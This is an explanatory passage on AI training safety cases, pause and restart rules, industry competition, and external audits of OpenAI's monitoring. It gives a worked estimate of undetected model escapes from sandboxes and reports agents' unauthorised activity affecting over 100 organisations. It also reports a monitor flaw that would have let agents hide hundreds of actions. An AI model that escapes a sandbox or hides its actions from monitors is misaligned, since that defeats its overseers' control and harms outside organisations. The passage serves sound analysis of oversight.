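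*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to decide whether to develop a model and whether to release it.

For a training run, the argument might be that the model rarely tries to escape, the sandbox stops nearly every attempt, and monitoring catches the rest before they do harm. Suppose the model tries to escape in one task in 1,000, the sandbox fails against one attempt in 100, and monitoring misses one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, one task in a million leads to an undetected escape, so a run with ten million tasks would have about ten.

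The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence is probably too generous. A model that finds a way past the sandbox may use it repeatedly, and one configuration mistake could weaken both the sandbox and the monitor. Monitoring must also be able to stop the model in time. The developer has to support each of these claims with tests, then check whether they fail together.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that under OpenAI's guidelines a second staff member looks for gaps, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders from research and safety then review the case with the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The dissenting report makes a particular person responsible for finding problems, a job nobody had on the night SOHO was lost.

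The guidelines also set conditions for stopping a run again. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If someone finds a new security hole that could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that relies on that safety case. After a serious incident, the company should investigate the cause and publish its findings. Together these rules cover most of what a restart criterion needs, although everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to continue.

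OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models show new and complex behaviour as they become more capable. Thezvi was unsure that the plan would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out fully. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, so the October restart was hardly a fair test of the complete process. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its decisions might go to an internal advisory group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

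### Waiting while competitors continue

A company that pauses can fall behind its competitors. Forkast writes that this is difficult for investors because the measures that prevent an escape also delay products that earn revenue. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards.

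Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause in February, before any of the summer incidents. It had previously promised not to proceed unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Under the new policy, it commits to delay development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relays a report in TIME, adds that the company also promised to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

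Anthropic's stated reason was that it could not make unilateral commitments. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, the world may get the same technology from less careful companies. This argument is serious, but the new rule requires little restraint from the industry as a whole. If every developer adopted it, only the one that considered itself the leader would ever have to delay, and only until a competitor caught up, so a company with a three-month lead would wait at most three months.

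The rule did not prevent Anthropic from pausing evaluations and training environments that summer, or from delaying the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it decided on the delay independently of any security incidents, so it was still willing to wait. But voluntary pauses give outsiders less assurance about what it will do next time.

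Under the waiting rule from SOHO's case, competition increases a company's losses from each day on hold. If rivals paused too, those losses would fall and each company could sensibly wait longer. The rule should also include losses to other people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An early restart can harm such organisations without giving them a share of the revenue, so a company that weighs only its own losses will tend to restart too soon.

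By the end of August, many Anthropic employees and some of its leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. Anthropic said it wanted a lawful way to coordinate as soon as possible, one that companies could verify. In late September, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and urged the government to find out quickly how close this was. Thezvi suggested a smaller step, arguing that Anthropic had a clear lead after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra and could reciprocate by holding back its larger models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up.

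By the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed limits on how far AI systems could exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed each agreed threshold. Shared standards would keep the more careful companies from falling behind, but the proposal left open who would enforce them.

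### What outsiders could check

OpenAI suggested basing those limits partly on how well a model predicts text. But its published results come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that such scores are difficult to compare between companies. Evidence for a restart is also hard to check, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has published its least favourable tests or has had other halts it never announced.

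A company may also benefit from announcing that it has held a model back. Before the summer pauses, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that withholding a model served Anthropic's "safety first" image and kept experts from validating the company's claims. A halt can be good publicity and still be the right decision, but an announcement alone doesn't show that the danger was real or that the repair worked.

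OpenAI said in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Anthropic described its reviewers' mistakes. These admissions make the companies' accounts more believable, though the companies still chose what to include.

The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitoring system. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information.

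The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it could not assess the protections behind the October restart. OpenAI has told the two groups that it fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified the fixes as of 22 October.
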